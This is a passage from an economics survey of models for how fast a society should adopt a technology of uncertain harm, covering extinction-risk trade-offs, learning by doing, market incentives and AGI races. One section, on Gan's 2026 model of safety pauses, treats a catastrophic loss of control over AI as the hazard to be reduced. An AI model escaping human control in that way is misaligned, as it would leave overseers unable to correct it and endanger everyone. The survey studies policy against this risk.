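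The trend towards zero adoption holds only for growth rates just under the discount rate. Above the discount rate the model has no solution, so the trend doesn't show what a planner should do under explosive growth. Raising the discount rate would let the model handle faster growth, but it would also change every date in the tables, and Acemoglu and Lensman chose 4% to match a risk-free interest rate of 4%.

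### What risk neutrality leaves out

The limit at the discount rate comes from risk neutrality. A risk-neutral planner values the millionth dollar of a person's consumption as much as the first, so the discounted sum becomes infinite if consumption keeps growing at or above the discount rate. Economists usually assume that extra consumption is worth less the more people already have. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly its value falls. At 0, the planner is risk-neutral. At 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so the discounted sum stays finite however fast the economy grows.

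Acemoglu and Lensman list risk neutrality among their simplifications and cite work by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner chooses how many years to run it, and for simplicity all the growth and risk arrive at once.

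The planner should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and extra years matter more. How long the AI should run depends on how quickly the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

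With log utility, the planner runs the AI until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, so the AI runs for 4.5 years at a total extinction risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it runs for 2.4 years at a risk of 2%. A risk-neutral planner would never turn it off.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is below the current value of a year of life, so the AI should not run at all with a coefficient of 1, 2 or 3. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Doubling the risk takes a planner with log utility from 40 years of use to none, which is a good reason not to treat any of these durations as advice.

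In his second model, Jones considers a one-time decision about whether to adopt the AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction upon adoption. He calculated the highest risk worth accepting. He also considered a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
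|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

These figures come from the working paper. Jones (2025) later summarized the published article in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and gave a cutoff of 2% or less whether the coefficient is 2 or 3, so the 4.9% figure deserves little weight.

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth hardly more than 10% growth, because both bring people close to the ceiling. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be just as good as a singularity, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI, so lower ordinary mortality directly offsets a higher risk of extinction. This reasoning treats the certain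 death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that many people would reject that equivalence, and rejecting it would lower the cutoffs.

The answer therefore depends mostly on the choice of coefficient, and the evidence does not settle which value is right. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2, on both sides of 1, and say this range comfortably covers reasonable estimates. They also point out that the method uses people's willingness to shift consumption over time to measure humanity's willingness to risk extinction. It isn't clear why the two should be the same.

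In Jones's models, the planner knows the chance of extinction from the start and never revises it, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. The models can therefore be used to decide whether to use a technology, and for how long, but they contain no reason to start slowly. Houlden (2024), an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, comes closer to a timing problem by letting society delay deployment for six months while safety research lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the pause raised welfare only when risk aversion was relatively low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, the postponed growth was worth more than the added safety.

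Jones's utility function can't simply be added to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. After a disaster, the damage from the stuck sectors grows faster than the old technology's output, so however few sectors are stuck, the damage eventually exceeds the rest of the economy's output and net consumption falls below zero. A risk-neutral planner discounts that distant collapse and accepts a small chance of it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or more, a fall in consumption to zero is infinitely bad, so the planner would never let sectors adopt while any chance of a disaster remained. This extreme result comes from assuming that damages grow forever, which also produces the paradox at 3.8%. A model with both learning and risk aversion would need some limit on how large the damage can get.

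## When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about harm at the same pace whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. He has in mind harms that depend on how people react, such as misinformation or disrupted schooling, which a laboratory test could easily miss.

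Gans concludes in the abstract of his 2025 *Economic Policy* article that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration" of AI adoption. His model supports this if people can stop using the technology. If they can't, the best start is often partial, and for an optimistic planner it is slower than it would be if learning were impossible.

### The two-period model

In each of two periods, the planner chooses a level of use x between 0 and 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d. Because d is larger than b, the planner would never use a technology known to be harmful. Second-period benefits and damages are multiplied by a discount factor β. (Gans writes δ for this factor, but here δ is the damage to society.) The numbers below come from the example that opened the report, with b = 1 and d = 3, except that β is now 0.9.

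If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period is equal to x, the level of use in the first. A safe technology never raises a false alarm. If nothing shows, µ falls to

µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx).

One period without harm lowers µ from 30% to 26% if a fifth of the economy used the technology, to 18% if half did, and to zero if everyone did. Full use therefore reveals within a single period whether the technology is harmful, which is an optimistic assumption about how quickly harm appears.

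The damage happens whether or not anyone notices it, so a unit of use in the first period has an expected value of b − µd. Without learning, the planner would use the technology fully if µ were below b/d, which is one third here, and otherwise not at all. Gans calls a planner optimistic if µ is below this level and pessimistic if it is above.

### If use can stop

Suppose the planner uses the technology fully in the second period unless harm has shown. Second-period use would be worth b − µd without learning. With probability µx, the planner discovers the harm and stops, which saves d − b. The value of both periods together is

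x(b − µd) + β[b − µd + µx(d − b)].

Every term that contains x is proportional to it, so partial use is never best. Full use in the first period is worth (b − µd) + β(1 − µ)b in total, since the planner continues only if the technology is safe. This is positive if

µ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

In the example the cutoff is 49%, compared with 33% without learning. At µ = 40%, the planner expects full use to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that the technology proves safe, which brings a discounted 0.9 in the second period, so full use is worth 0.34. The cutoff formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the cutoff at 90%, but the draft's own formula for total value implies a plus sign.

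A small trial would be a mistake for this planner. If less than a quarter of the economy uses the technology, µ stays above one third even if no harm appears. The planner would then not use the technology in the second period whatever the trial showed, so the first-period loss would bring no benefit. Above a quarter, each extra unit of use adds 0.52 to the total, so the planner should adopt the technology throughout the economy.

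For an optimistic planner, learning makes first-period use more valuable but doesn't change the decision, since full use was already best. Only planners with µ between 33% and 49% act differently because they can learn. This range shrinks if use reveals less. If full use had only a 50% chance of exposing a harmful technology within the period, the range would start at 40%.

### If use cannot stop

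Gans models irreversible use by requiring second-period use to be at least as high as first-period use. If harm shows, those who have adopted the technology are stuck with it, and the planner can only keep the others out. The total value becomes

(x + β)(b − µd) + βµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what the planner would get without learning, and the second is the value of learning. The second part contains x because early use exposes the harm, and 1 − x because the discovery helps only those who have not adopted yet. The product x(1 − x) is zero if nobody or everybody adopts first, and largest if half the economy does.

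The best level of first-period use is

x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2βµ(d − b)),

with full use whenever the formula gives 1 or more. An optimistic planner starts with more than half the economy and a pessimistic one with less than half. In the example, full use is best up to µ = 21%. At 30% the planner should start with 59% of the economy, which is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full use and 0.09 for waiting. At 35% the best start is 46%, and it is worth 0.09, although without learning the planner would never touch the technology.

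A pessimistic planner must also check that the total is positive, since staying out is worth zero. The total stops being positive at about 37%. There the best start drops from 41% of the economy to zero, because a smaller start would reveal the harm too rarely to be worthwhile. The upper limit in Gans's draft works out to 42%, but that is the point where the planner would no longer expand even after a clean record. A planner at 40% would still expand after a clean record, but the best partial start loses 0.09 on average, so the planner should stay out.

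If full use had only a 50% chance of exposing the harm, a partial start would be best between 26% and 35%, instead of between 21% and 37%. Less informative use narrows this range at both ends, so the best choice is more often the one that would be best without learning.

### The two kinds of learning compared

Gans adds learning by waiting to the same model. A laboratory has a fixed chance of discovering the harm during the first period, however little people use the technology. His table compares first-period use under each kind of learning with first-period use when nobody can learn.

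| | Use can stop | Use cannot stop, optimistic planner | Use cannot stop, pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower | Faster |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower | No change |

The entries show whether learning tends to raise or lower first-period use, but sometimes it has no effect. The next table gives the best level of first-period use in the example. For learning by waiting, the laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering the harm. If use can stop, learning by waiting leaves first-period use the same as in the "No learning" column.

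| Chance of harm, µ | No learning | By doing, use can stop | By doing, use cannot stop | By waiting, use cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 46% | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to Economic Policy's summary, there is no reason to delay when only real-world use can reveal harms. The table contradicts this for a planner between 21% and 33% who cannot reverse adoption. That planner would adopt everywhere if learning were impossible, but holds off in part of the economy because learning is possible. The summary does add that irreversibility weakens the argument.

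Learning by waiting also affects later periods. When µ is 35%, a pessimistic planner does not adopt at first, with or without a laboratory. But a quiet period in the laboratory lowers µ to 21%, and the planner then adopts. Without the laboratory, the planner would never adopt.

At 30% with irreversible use, the planner does as well with a laboratory as with learning from users if the laboratory has a 35% chance of detecting a harmful technology in one period. That chance is enough because nobody gets stuck with the technology while the laboratory tests it. If use can stop, the laboratory would have to be certain to detect the harm, since full use also detects it with certainty and the planner collects the benefit in the meantime.

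Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for things that behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but badly when harm depends on behaviour. Generative AI, for example, may at first make school assessment harder and discourage pupils, but in the long run give them new and personal ways to learn. A short test would find only the harm. The effects of a social media algorithm could instead look harmless in a test and turn out to be serious once everyone uses it. Delay and early use both have drawbacks in such cases, and Gans does not try to say whether laboratory tests or use is the better way to learn in general.

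### Learning from breakdowns

Gans's planner makes one decision, receives one piece of news and then decides again. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) model machines of unknown reliability, and news about them can arrive at any moment. One of their examples is lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787.

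In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at rate λ in full use. Each breakdown costs h on average. Using the machine half as much halves the rate, so this is learning by doing, and a single breakdown proves that the machine is bad. In Gans's terms, b is what the user saves each year by giving up the old machine, and d is λh, the average yearly cost of breakdowns in a bad machine.

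Consider a planner who uses the technology fully until it breaks down and then abandons it. If it is safe, the benefit continues forever and is worth b/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. If it is harmful, the planner loses d − b a year until the first breakdown, and that stream is worth (d − b)/(ρ + λ). Starting is worthwhile if

(1 − µ)b/ρ > µ(d − b)/(ρ + λ).

The condition is easier to read in odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of safety:

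µ/(1 − µ) < (1 + λ/ρ) × b/(d − b).

Without learning, the limit is b/(d − b). Learning multiplies it by 1 + λ/ρ, where λ is the rate at which breakdowns reveal the truth and ρ is the planner's discount rate. In Gans's reversible case, the multiplier is 1 + β and the rest of the formula is the same.

With b = 1, d = 3 and a discount rate of 4%, the cutoff is 33% without learning. With learning, it rises to 38% if a bad technology takes 100 years on average to break down, 53% if it takes 20 years, 64% if it takes 10, and 93% if it takes one. The average yearly damage is 3 in every case, so a technology that breaks down less often does more damage each time. If it breaks down once every 20 years on average, each breakdown does damage equal to 60 times the yearly benefit.

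If the chance of harm is even and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to break down, the planner should therefore use the technology everywhere. The planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first year, and µ takes almost 14 years without a breakdown to fall to one third, the level at which a year's expected benefit equals its expected harm. The planner accepts these losses because a safe technology will bring its benefit forever and a harmful one will be abandoned at the first breakdown. This reasoning depends on the assumption that abandonment is immediate and complete.

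The benefit, the damage and the speed of learning are all proportional to use, so if some use is worthwhile, more is better, and partial use is never best. Once the planner has started, µ falls for as long as no breakdown occurs, so the case for stopping weakens and only a breakdown ends use. If learning came from good news instead, such as a breakthrough, the planner would grow more pessimistic while no news arrived and might eventually stop.

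Keller and Rady also allow a good technology to break down occasionally, so a breakdown suggests that the technology is bad but doesn't prove it. If a good technology breaks down once in 50 years on average and a bad one once in 10, a breakdown raises µ from 20% to 56%, but from 5% only to 21%. A planner who starts at 5% may therefore continue after a breakdown that would make one who starts at 20% stop. The best policy is still to use the technology fully when µ is below some cutoff and not at all when it is above, but the cutoff no longer has a simple formula.

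Users who pool their experience learn faster. With N users the multiplier becomes 1 + Nλ/ρ, so two users with a 20-year average wait should start together at any µ up to 64%, compared with 53% for one user alone. This assumes that they coordinate their decisions. But a firm that can watch others take the risk has a reason to delay adoption.

### Why starting small can be best

In both models with reversible adoption, the planner adopts everywhere or nowhere. In Gans's model, a partial start is best only when early adopters cannot go back, because the evidence they produce protects those who have not adopted yet. The planner then holds back part of the economy even though its sectors are all alike. Adoption is gradual for a different reason in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where identical sectors would all switch together.

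*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) extends the idea beyond two periods. People choose when to adopt a technology and cannot go back. Adopters keep producing noisy public evidence about whether the technology is good, so evidence arrives faster as adoption grows. Beliefs can move up or down, and no single event is conclusive. The best policy sets a level of adoption for each level of confidence. The planner lets more people adopt whenever confidence reaches a new high, and holds adoption still when confidence falls.

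Two effects determine that level. Each extra adopter speeds up learning for everyone who comes later, which favours adopting now, but gives up the chance to benefit from what others learn, which favours waiting. The first effect is stronger early on, because many people are still uncommitted. A planner who can learn adopts more than one who cannot when confidence is low, and less when it is high, as in Gans's irreversible case. In their simulations, adoption follows an S-shaped path if the technology is in fact good.

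The result requires early adopters to keep producing evidence after they adopt. A few early users are valuable because the planner can watch them for a while. If each produced only a single signal at the moment of adoption, waiting would reveal nothing more, and the planner would have no reason to pause between adopters.

Even under the best policy, some people adopt a harmful technology, because it can have a run of good results and those who adopt during the run cannot undo the decision. The chance of such a run follows from Bayes' rule alone. If µ starts at 30%, a harmful technology has a 26% chance of looking, at some point, no more than 10% likely to be harmful. If the planner admits everybody once µ falls to 10%, roughly one in four harmful technologies will reach the whole economy. A stricter rule lowers that figure but keeps people away from safe technologies for longer.

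In Laiho and colleagues' model, adopters differ in how much they gain, which is a reason for gradual adoption. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) removes that reason by studying a single investor for whom every unit of a project is worth the same. For example, the investor might buy into a start-up and, with a larger stake, gain access to board meetings that reveal more information. The investor also learns a little before investing, so the model combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. The best policy can still be to invest in small steps, adding more only when confidence passes a limit that rises with the amount already invested. The proof requires conditions on how the speed of learning rises with scale. In one example, the investor gains ten times as much information per unit of time at full investment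 as at no investment.

The right size for the initial rollout depends on how much a small group of users can reveal. Gans sets the chance of detecting the harm equal to x, the share of the economy using the technology, so adoption by a tenth of the economy has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it. The table shows results under other assumptions about detection, with the rest of the irreversible example unchanged.

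| Chance that use by a share x exposes the harm | Best start at µ = 30% | Best start at µ = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10x, up to certainty at a tenth of the economy | 10% | 10% |
| Square root of x | 41% | 30% |
| x (Gans) | 59% | 46% |
| x squared | 75% | 62% |

If adoption in a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal everything, the planner needs to start with no more than that, and the start is worth 0.59 at µ = 30%, about twice as much as under Gans's assumption. If harm shows mainly at scale, the best start is larger and worth less, at 0.24. A smaller start would do less irreversible damage, but the planner would learn very little from it before the next, larger step.

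Diminishing returns to use can also make a small start best when use can stop. In the reversible case at µ = 40%, full use is worth 0.34 if the chance of detection equals x. If a tenth of the economy reveals everything, a trial of that size is worth 0.52, because the planner gets the same information for a tenth of the expected first-period loss. An optimistic planner would still adopt everywhere at once, because first-period use brings an expected gain and there is no loss to limit. (When the planner's estimate of µ may itself be wrong, choosing the size of such a beta test becomes a problem of its own.)

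### Discovering a danger and finding a remedy

In the models so far, the planner learns only whether the technology is harmful. That knowledge doesn't make the technology safer, and the planner can respond only by stopping. But society may also find a way to reduce the harm, and time spent looking for one can be worthwhile even when waiting doesn't reveal whether the harm is real.

Gans treats remedies as investments that lower d. His examples are social security and education for people whose jobs disappear, tools against misinformation, stronger cybersecurity, and archives with tamper-proof time stamps that would expose forged historical records. He also proposes funding a variety of AI designs, because markets tend to concentrate on a few and a regulator can steer firms away from a harmful dominant design only if a workable alternative exists.

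He then asks whether remedies and early use for learning reinforce or replace each other. When d is smaller, discovering the harm saves less, so a planner who learns by doing gains less from learning. The 2024 draft infers that, if use can stop, lowering d would reduce adoption, but that doesn't follow. For each unit of first-period use, lowering d by one unit reduces the value of learning by βµ but reduces the expected first-period damage by µ, which is more, so remedies still bring adoption forward. If a remedy cut d from 3 to 2 in the example, the cutoff for full use would rise from 49% to 66%. With irreversible use, the best initial level of use would rise from 59% of the economy to all of it at µ = 30%, and from 46% to 98% at µ = 35%.

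Fixes for a technology's harms take time to develop, so the prospect of a fix can be a reason to delay adoption. Economic Policy's summary leaves this reason out, since it justifies a pause by what can be learned about the harms in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo include it by assuming that a harmful technology becomes safe at some rate over time. They set a lower rate when the technology is more widely used, on the grounds that harm at a large scale is harder to put right. Under these assumptions, waiting is valuable even if only use can reveal the harm.

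The two-period example shows how likely a remedy must be for waiting to be better, in the extreme case where researchers can find one only while nobody uses the technology and the planner learns nothing else by waiting. At µ = 30% with irreversible use, waiting one period is better than starting at 59% if the chance of a remedy is above 23%. If use can stop, the chance has to be above 79%, because full use at the start is worth much more when the planner can abandon a harmful technology.

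In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when time spent on a remedy lowers the danger. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. The danger is a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and the hazard is the chance each month that this happens, given that it has not happened already. Part of the hazard comes from running the current AI model and part from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazard by the same proportion. The dangers are known from the start, so his model has no counterpart to Gans's discovery of harm, but the regulator does not know how productive safety research will be.

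Suppose the laboratory pauses its capability research and afterwards follows exactly the path it would have followed without the pause. Let A be the total hazard still ahead on that path, m the monthly rate at which safety research lowers it, and w the monthly hazard of running the current model while standing still. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if and only if

mA > w.

The left side is the rate at which research removes future hazard, and the right side is the rate at which the laboratory incurs hazard while it waits. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds risk.

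Gan illustrates the condition with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the most dangerous stretch of AI development lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. In Gan's calibration, a month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard, or about 0.11, while waiting that month adds about 0.002. A 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of research to reproduce the 40% figure, so it is not evidence of what a real pause would achieve.

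The sign of the effect is more robust than its size. At the start of the scenario, a pause lowers the risk as long as a month of research removes more than about 0.2% of later hazard. Someone who thinks the overall danger is much smaller than 75% would scale A and w down together and get the same threshold. But the threshold leaves out what customers lose while they wait for better models, so a pause that lowers the risk may still not be worthwhile.

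A pause becomes less valuable as development proceeds, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. In the scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at about month 16 of the 18. That point is closer to month 17 if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause, and closer to month 15 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

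Remedies may depend on progress with the technology, since stronger models could make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by letting research productivity triple over the 18 months, and finds that the best time to begin a 12-month pause is still the start. If productivity instead stays constant but half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, the best time to begin is month 2. With both changes it is month 9, and the pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

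## Why markets adopt too fast, and when they adopt too slowly

So far we have assumed that a planner sets the speed of adoption. In practice, firms and individuals each decide when to adopt. They adopt too fast when other people suffer much of the harm, or when whoever moves first takes most of the gains. They adopt too slowly when they can learn from other people's use without taking the risk themselves.

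### The firm's decision

Acemoglu and Lensman put one firm in charge of each sector and let it keep the sector's whole output as profit. The firm discounts the future at the planner's rate, gives harm the same probability µ and has the same chance η of getting stuck. It differs from the planner only in counting the private damage γ instead of the social damage δ, and γ is never larger than δ. The firm uses the new technology before a disaster if

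αQN − QO > µλη [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − γ)QN/(ρ − gN)].

The planner lets a sector adopt once the damage threshold L exceeds δ, while the firm adopts once L exceeds γ. Suppose a sector's damage would be four times its output and the firm would bear half the damage. With the baseline numbers, the firm adopts in about year 29, but the planner would wait until about year 40.

Market adoption and the planner's adoption both depend on L, so they respond to the growth rates in the same way (Proposition 5), and both fall towards zero as gN approaches the discount rate. The paradox of the fast-improving technology therefore arises in markets too, because a firm that might get stuck with its own growing losses holds back for the same reasons as the planner.

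### How far ahead the market runs

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by making private damages the square root of social damages. Firms then bear all of the damage in a sector where it would equal the sector's output, but 45% in a sector where it would be five times output. Firms in the most dangerous sectors therefore ignore the largest share of the harm. The next table gives the share of sectors using the technology if no disaster strikes.

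| Year | Planner, gN = 2.6% | Market, gN = 2.6% | Planner, gN = 3.8% | Market, gN = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

At the lower growth rate, the market and the planner both start adopting just after year 18, because the least dangerous sector bears all the damage it causes. The market finishes before year 31 and the planner just after year 43, about 13 years later. At the higher growth rate, the planner finishes more than 18 years after the market.

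Proposition 6 describes the distortion whenever sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages. At any date, the market has admitted sectors at least as dangerous as those the planner would admit. The market's threshold, the highest social damage among the sectors it has admitted, rises faster than the planner's wherever an extra unit of social damage adds less than one unit to the firm's private damage. If private damages flatten out as social damages grow, as they do with a square root, the market's threshold is also more convex than the planner's. In year 30 the planner would be adding about 3.5% of sectors a year, and the market adds about 15%.

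Adopting too early does less harm than the curves suggest. A sector with average damage adopts about eight years early, and society loses only 2% of the discounted gain it could have had. The most dangerous sector adopts about 13 years early, and society loses 6%. These losses are small because shifting adoption by a few years near the best date changes the gain very little, and because firms in this example abandon the technology after a disaster whenever they can.

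### Firms that have no reason to stop

In Propositions 5 and 6, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each firm's own damage is at least as large as the output it gets from the technology, so every firm wants to quit once the harm is known. Their example of a bad incentive, disinformation on social media, does not fit this assumption, because a platform that profits from a harmful technology will not drop it.

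A firm that bears none of the damage adopts the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one, which in the baseline is at the very start, and has no reason to stop after a disaster. In a sector with average damage, society's expected loss is then equal to 12 years of the sector's initial output, compared with an expected gain of 13.7 years if firms adopted at the best date. Most of the loss comes from continued use after the harm is known.

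In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman let damages be small enough that a harmful technology eventually becomes worth using. Firms then go back to it too soon after a disaster. In a sector whose damage would be half its output, the planner would return to the technology in year 116, but a firm that bears half of that damage returns in year 48, when the new technology is only a third better than the old. Because the firm can return early, it also worries less about getting stuck, so before any disaster it starts using the technology in year 3 instead of year 8.

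The appendix also contains a proof that whenever the planner would use the technology in a sector before a disaster, the firm would too, so an unregulated market in this model never adopts too slowly. Because learning in the model comes from waiting, a firm's use of the technology teaches nobody anything, and the only effect the firm can ignore is harm.

### The wrong sectors first

A market can also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a platform's use of AI would do damage equal to five times its output, of which the platform would bear 1.2 times its output. A second sector would do damage equal to twice its output and bear all of it. The planner would have the second sector adopt in year 29 and the platform in year 43. Without intervention, the second sector still adopts in year 29, but the platform adopts in year 21. If sectors with higher social damages always have lower private damages,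 the market's order is the exact reverse of the planner's.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that even when the market's total adoption curve is similar to the planner's, the wrong sectors may be adopting. In their model, an unregulated market could match the planner's curve exactly only if every firm bore all the damage it caused, because private damages never exceed social ones. But a uniform tax could slow total adoption to the right level while the wrong sectors still adopted first, so the warning matters most for policy.

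### Racing to be first

A firm in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can wait and adopt later on the same terms, because it has no rivals. Racing changes this. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the cognitive tasks people can. He has the United States and China in mind. Deploying first costs I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize of V. The probability of safety, p, rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

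first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: −(1 − p)D.

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so it drops out when a player compares being first with letting the rival be first. Being first is better whenever pV exceeds I, however large D is. A player with no rival would deploy only if pV exceeded I + (1 − p)D. A planner who counts both players' losses would deploy only if pV exceeded I + 2(1 − p)D.

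With I = 1 and p = 90%, a racing player deploys once the prize is worth 1.1. If D is 20, a player alone would wait for a prize of 3.3 and the planner for 5.6. If D is 200, those thresholds rise to 23 and 46, but the racing player still deploys at 1.1. The range of prizes at which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region," widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on what a player expects the rival to do. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and D is 20. Deploying first brings −1.2 and deploying second brings −2, but if neither player deploys, both get 0. A player who trusted the rival to wait would wait too, so mutual restraint is also a stable outcome. The size of D is irrelevant only to a player who is convinced that the rival is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges that earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds a stable cooperative outcome when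 the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. Whether that is true depends on how well each side can observe the other.

Mistrust of a rival's safety work makes things worse. If the players in the example put their own chance of a safe system at 90% and the rival's at 85%, with D at 20, each would deploy even a worthless system, merely to keep the rival from going first. A larger D then speeds the race up. (Developers may also misjudge their own risks, which is a separate problem.)

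*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds the choice of how carefully to build. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of existential catastrophe but slows them down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

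Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. A firm can also gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer pace, because its competitors then slow down too. This is another difference from Tan's model, where the players choose only when to deploy.

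More rivals do not always mean more danger, though. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown limit. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each further competitor reduces recklessness. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Rivalry is dangerous in both models, but they differ on whether a third or a tenth rival adds to the danger, so the number of competitors is a poor measure of risk without knowing what they compete on.

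### When nobody wants to go first

Learning by doing pushes markets in the opposite direction, toward adopting too slowly. Each user produces evidence that can help others, and a user who ignores that benefit adopts too little or too late. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models this with many players who each choose repeatedly between a familiar option and one of uncertain value, and who can see each other's results. Information is then a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and players are tempted to let others do the experimenting.

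Bolton and Harris also found an effect that counters this free-riding. A player may experiment more now because good results will persuade others to experiment too, and the player can then learn from their results. This encouragement effect disappears when there are thousands of users, each too small to influence what others do later.

Gans's two-period model shows how large the effect of free-riding can be. This example uses the earlier numbers with irreversible use, and assumes each firm bears all the damage from its own use. At µ = 30%, a firm that adopts at once expects 0.19 over the two periods. If a share x of firms adopts in the first period, a firm that waits expects 0.09 + 0.54x, because it can stay out if the early adopters suffer damage. Firms keep adopting until these expected values are equal, which happens when x is 19%, whereas the planner would start with 59%.

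| Chance of harm, µ | Planner's first-period use | Market's first-period use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 78% | 56% |
| 30% | 59% | 19% |
| 35% | 46% | 0 |

At 35%, nobody adopts first, so nobody ever learns about the harms. At 30%, the market outcome is worth 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the planner's start. Free-riding eliminates the whole value of learning, since 0.19 is exactly what society would get if everyone adopted at once and learned nothing in time to use it.

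If firms can stop using the technology, they adopt it too slowly. A small firm will see other firms' results whether or not it adopts, so it adopts in the first period only if it expects to gain in that period, which requires µ to be below 33%. The planner would adopt everywhere for µ up to 49%.

### Better evidence can make free-riding worse

In the irreversible example, the problem grows when users' experiences spread more easily. If use by a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal the truth with certainty, then at µ = 30% the planner starts with 10% of firms, and that start is worth 0.59. The market starts with under 2% of firms, and its start is still worth only 0.19.

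Frick and Ishii (2024) found a similar result in continuous time in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*. Their consumers are identical and patient, and each gets occasional chances to adopt a product that is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Adoption is irreversible. A bad product breaks down in public more often when more people are adopting it, and a single breakdown proves it is bad.

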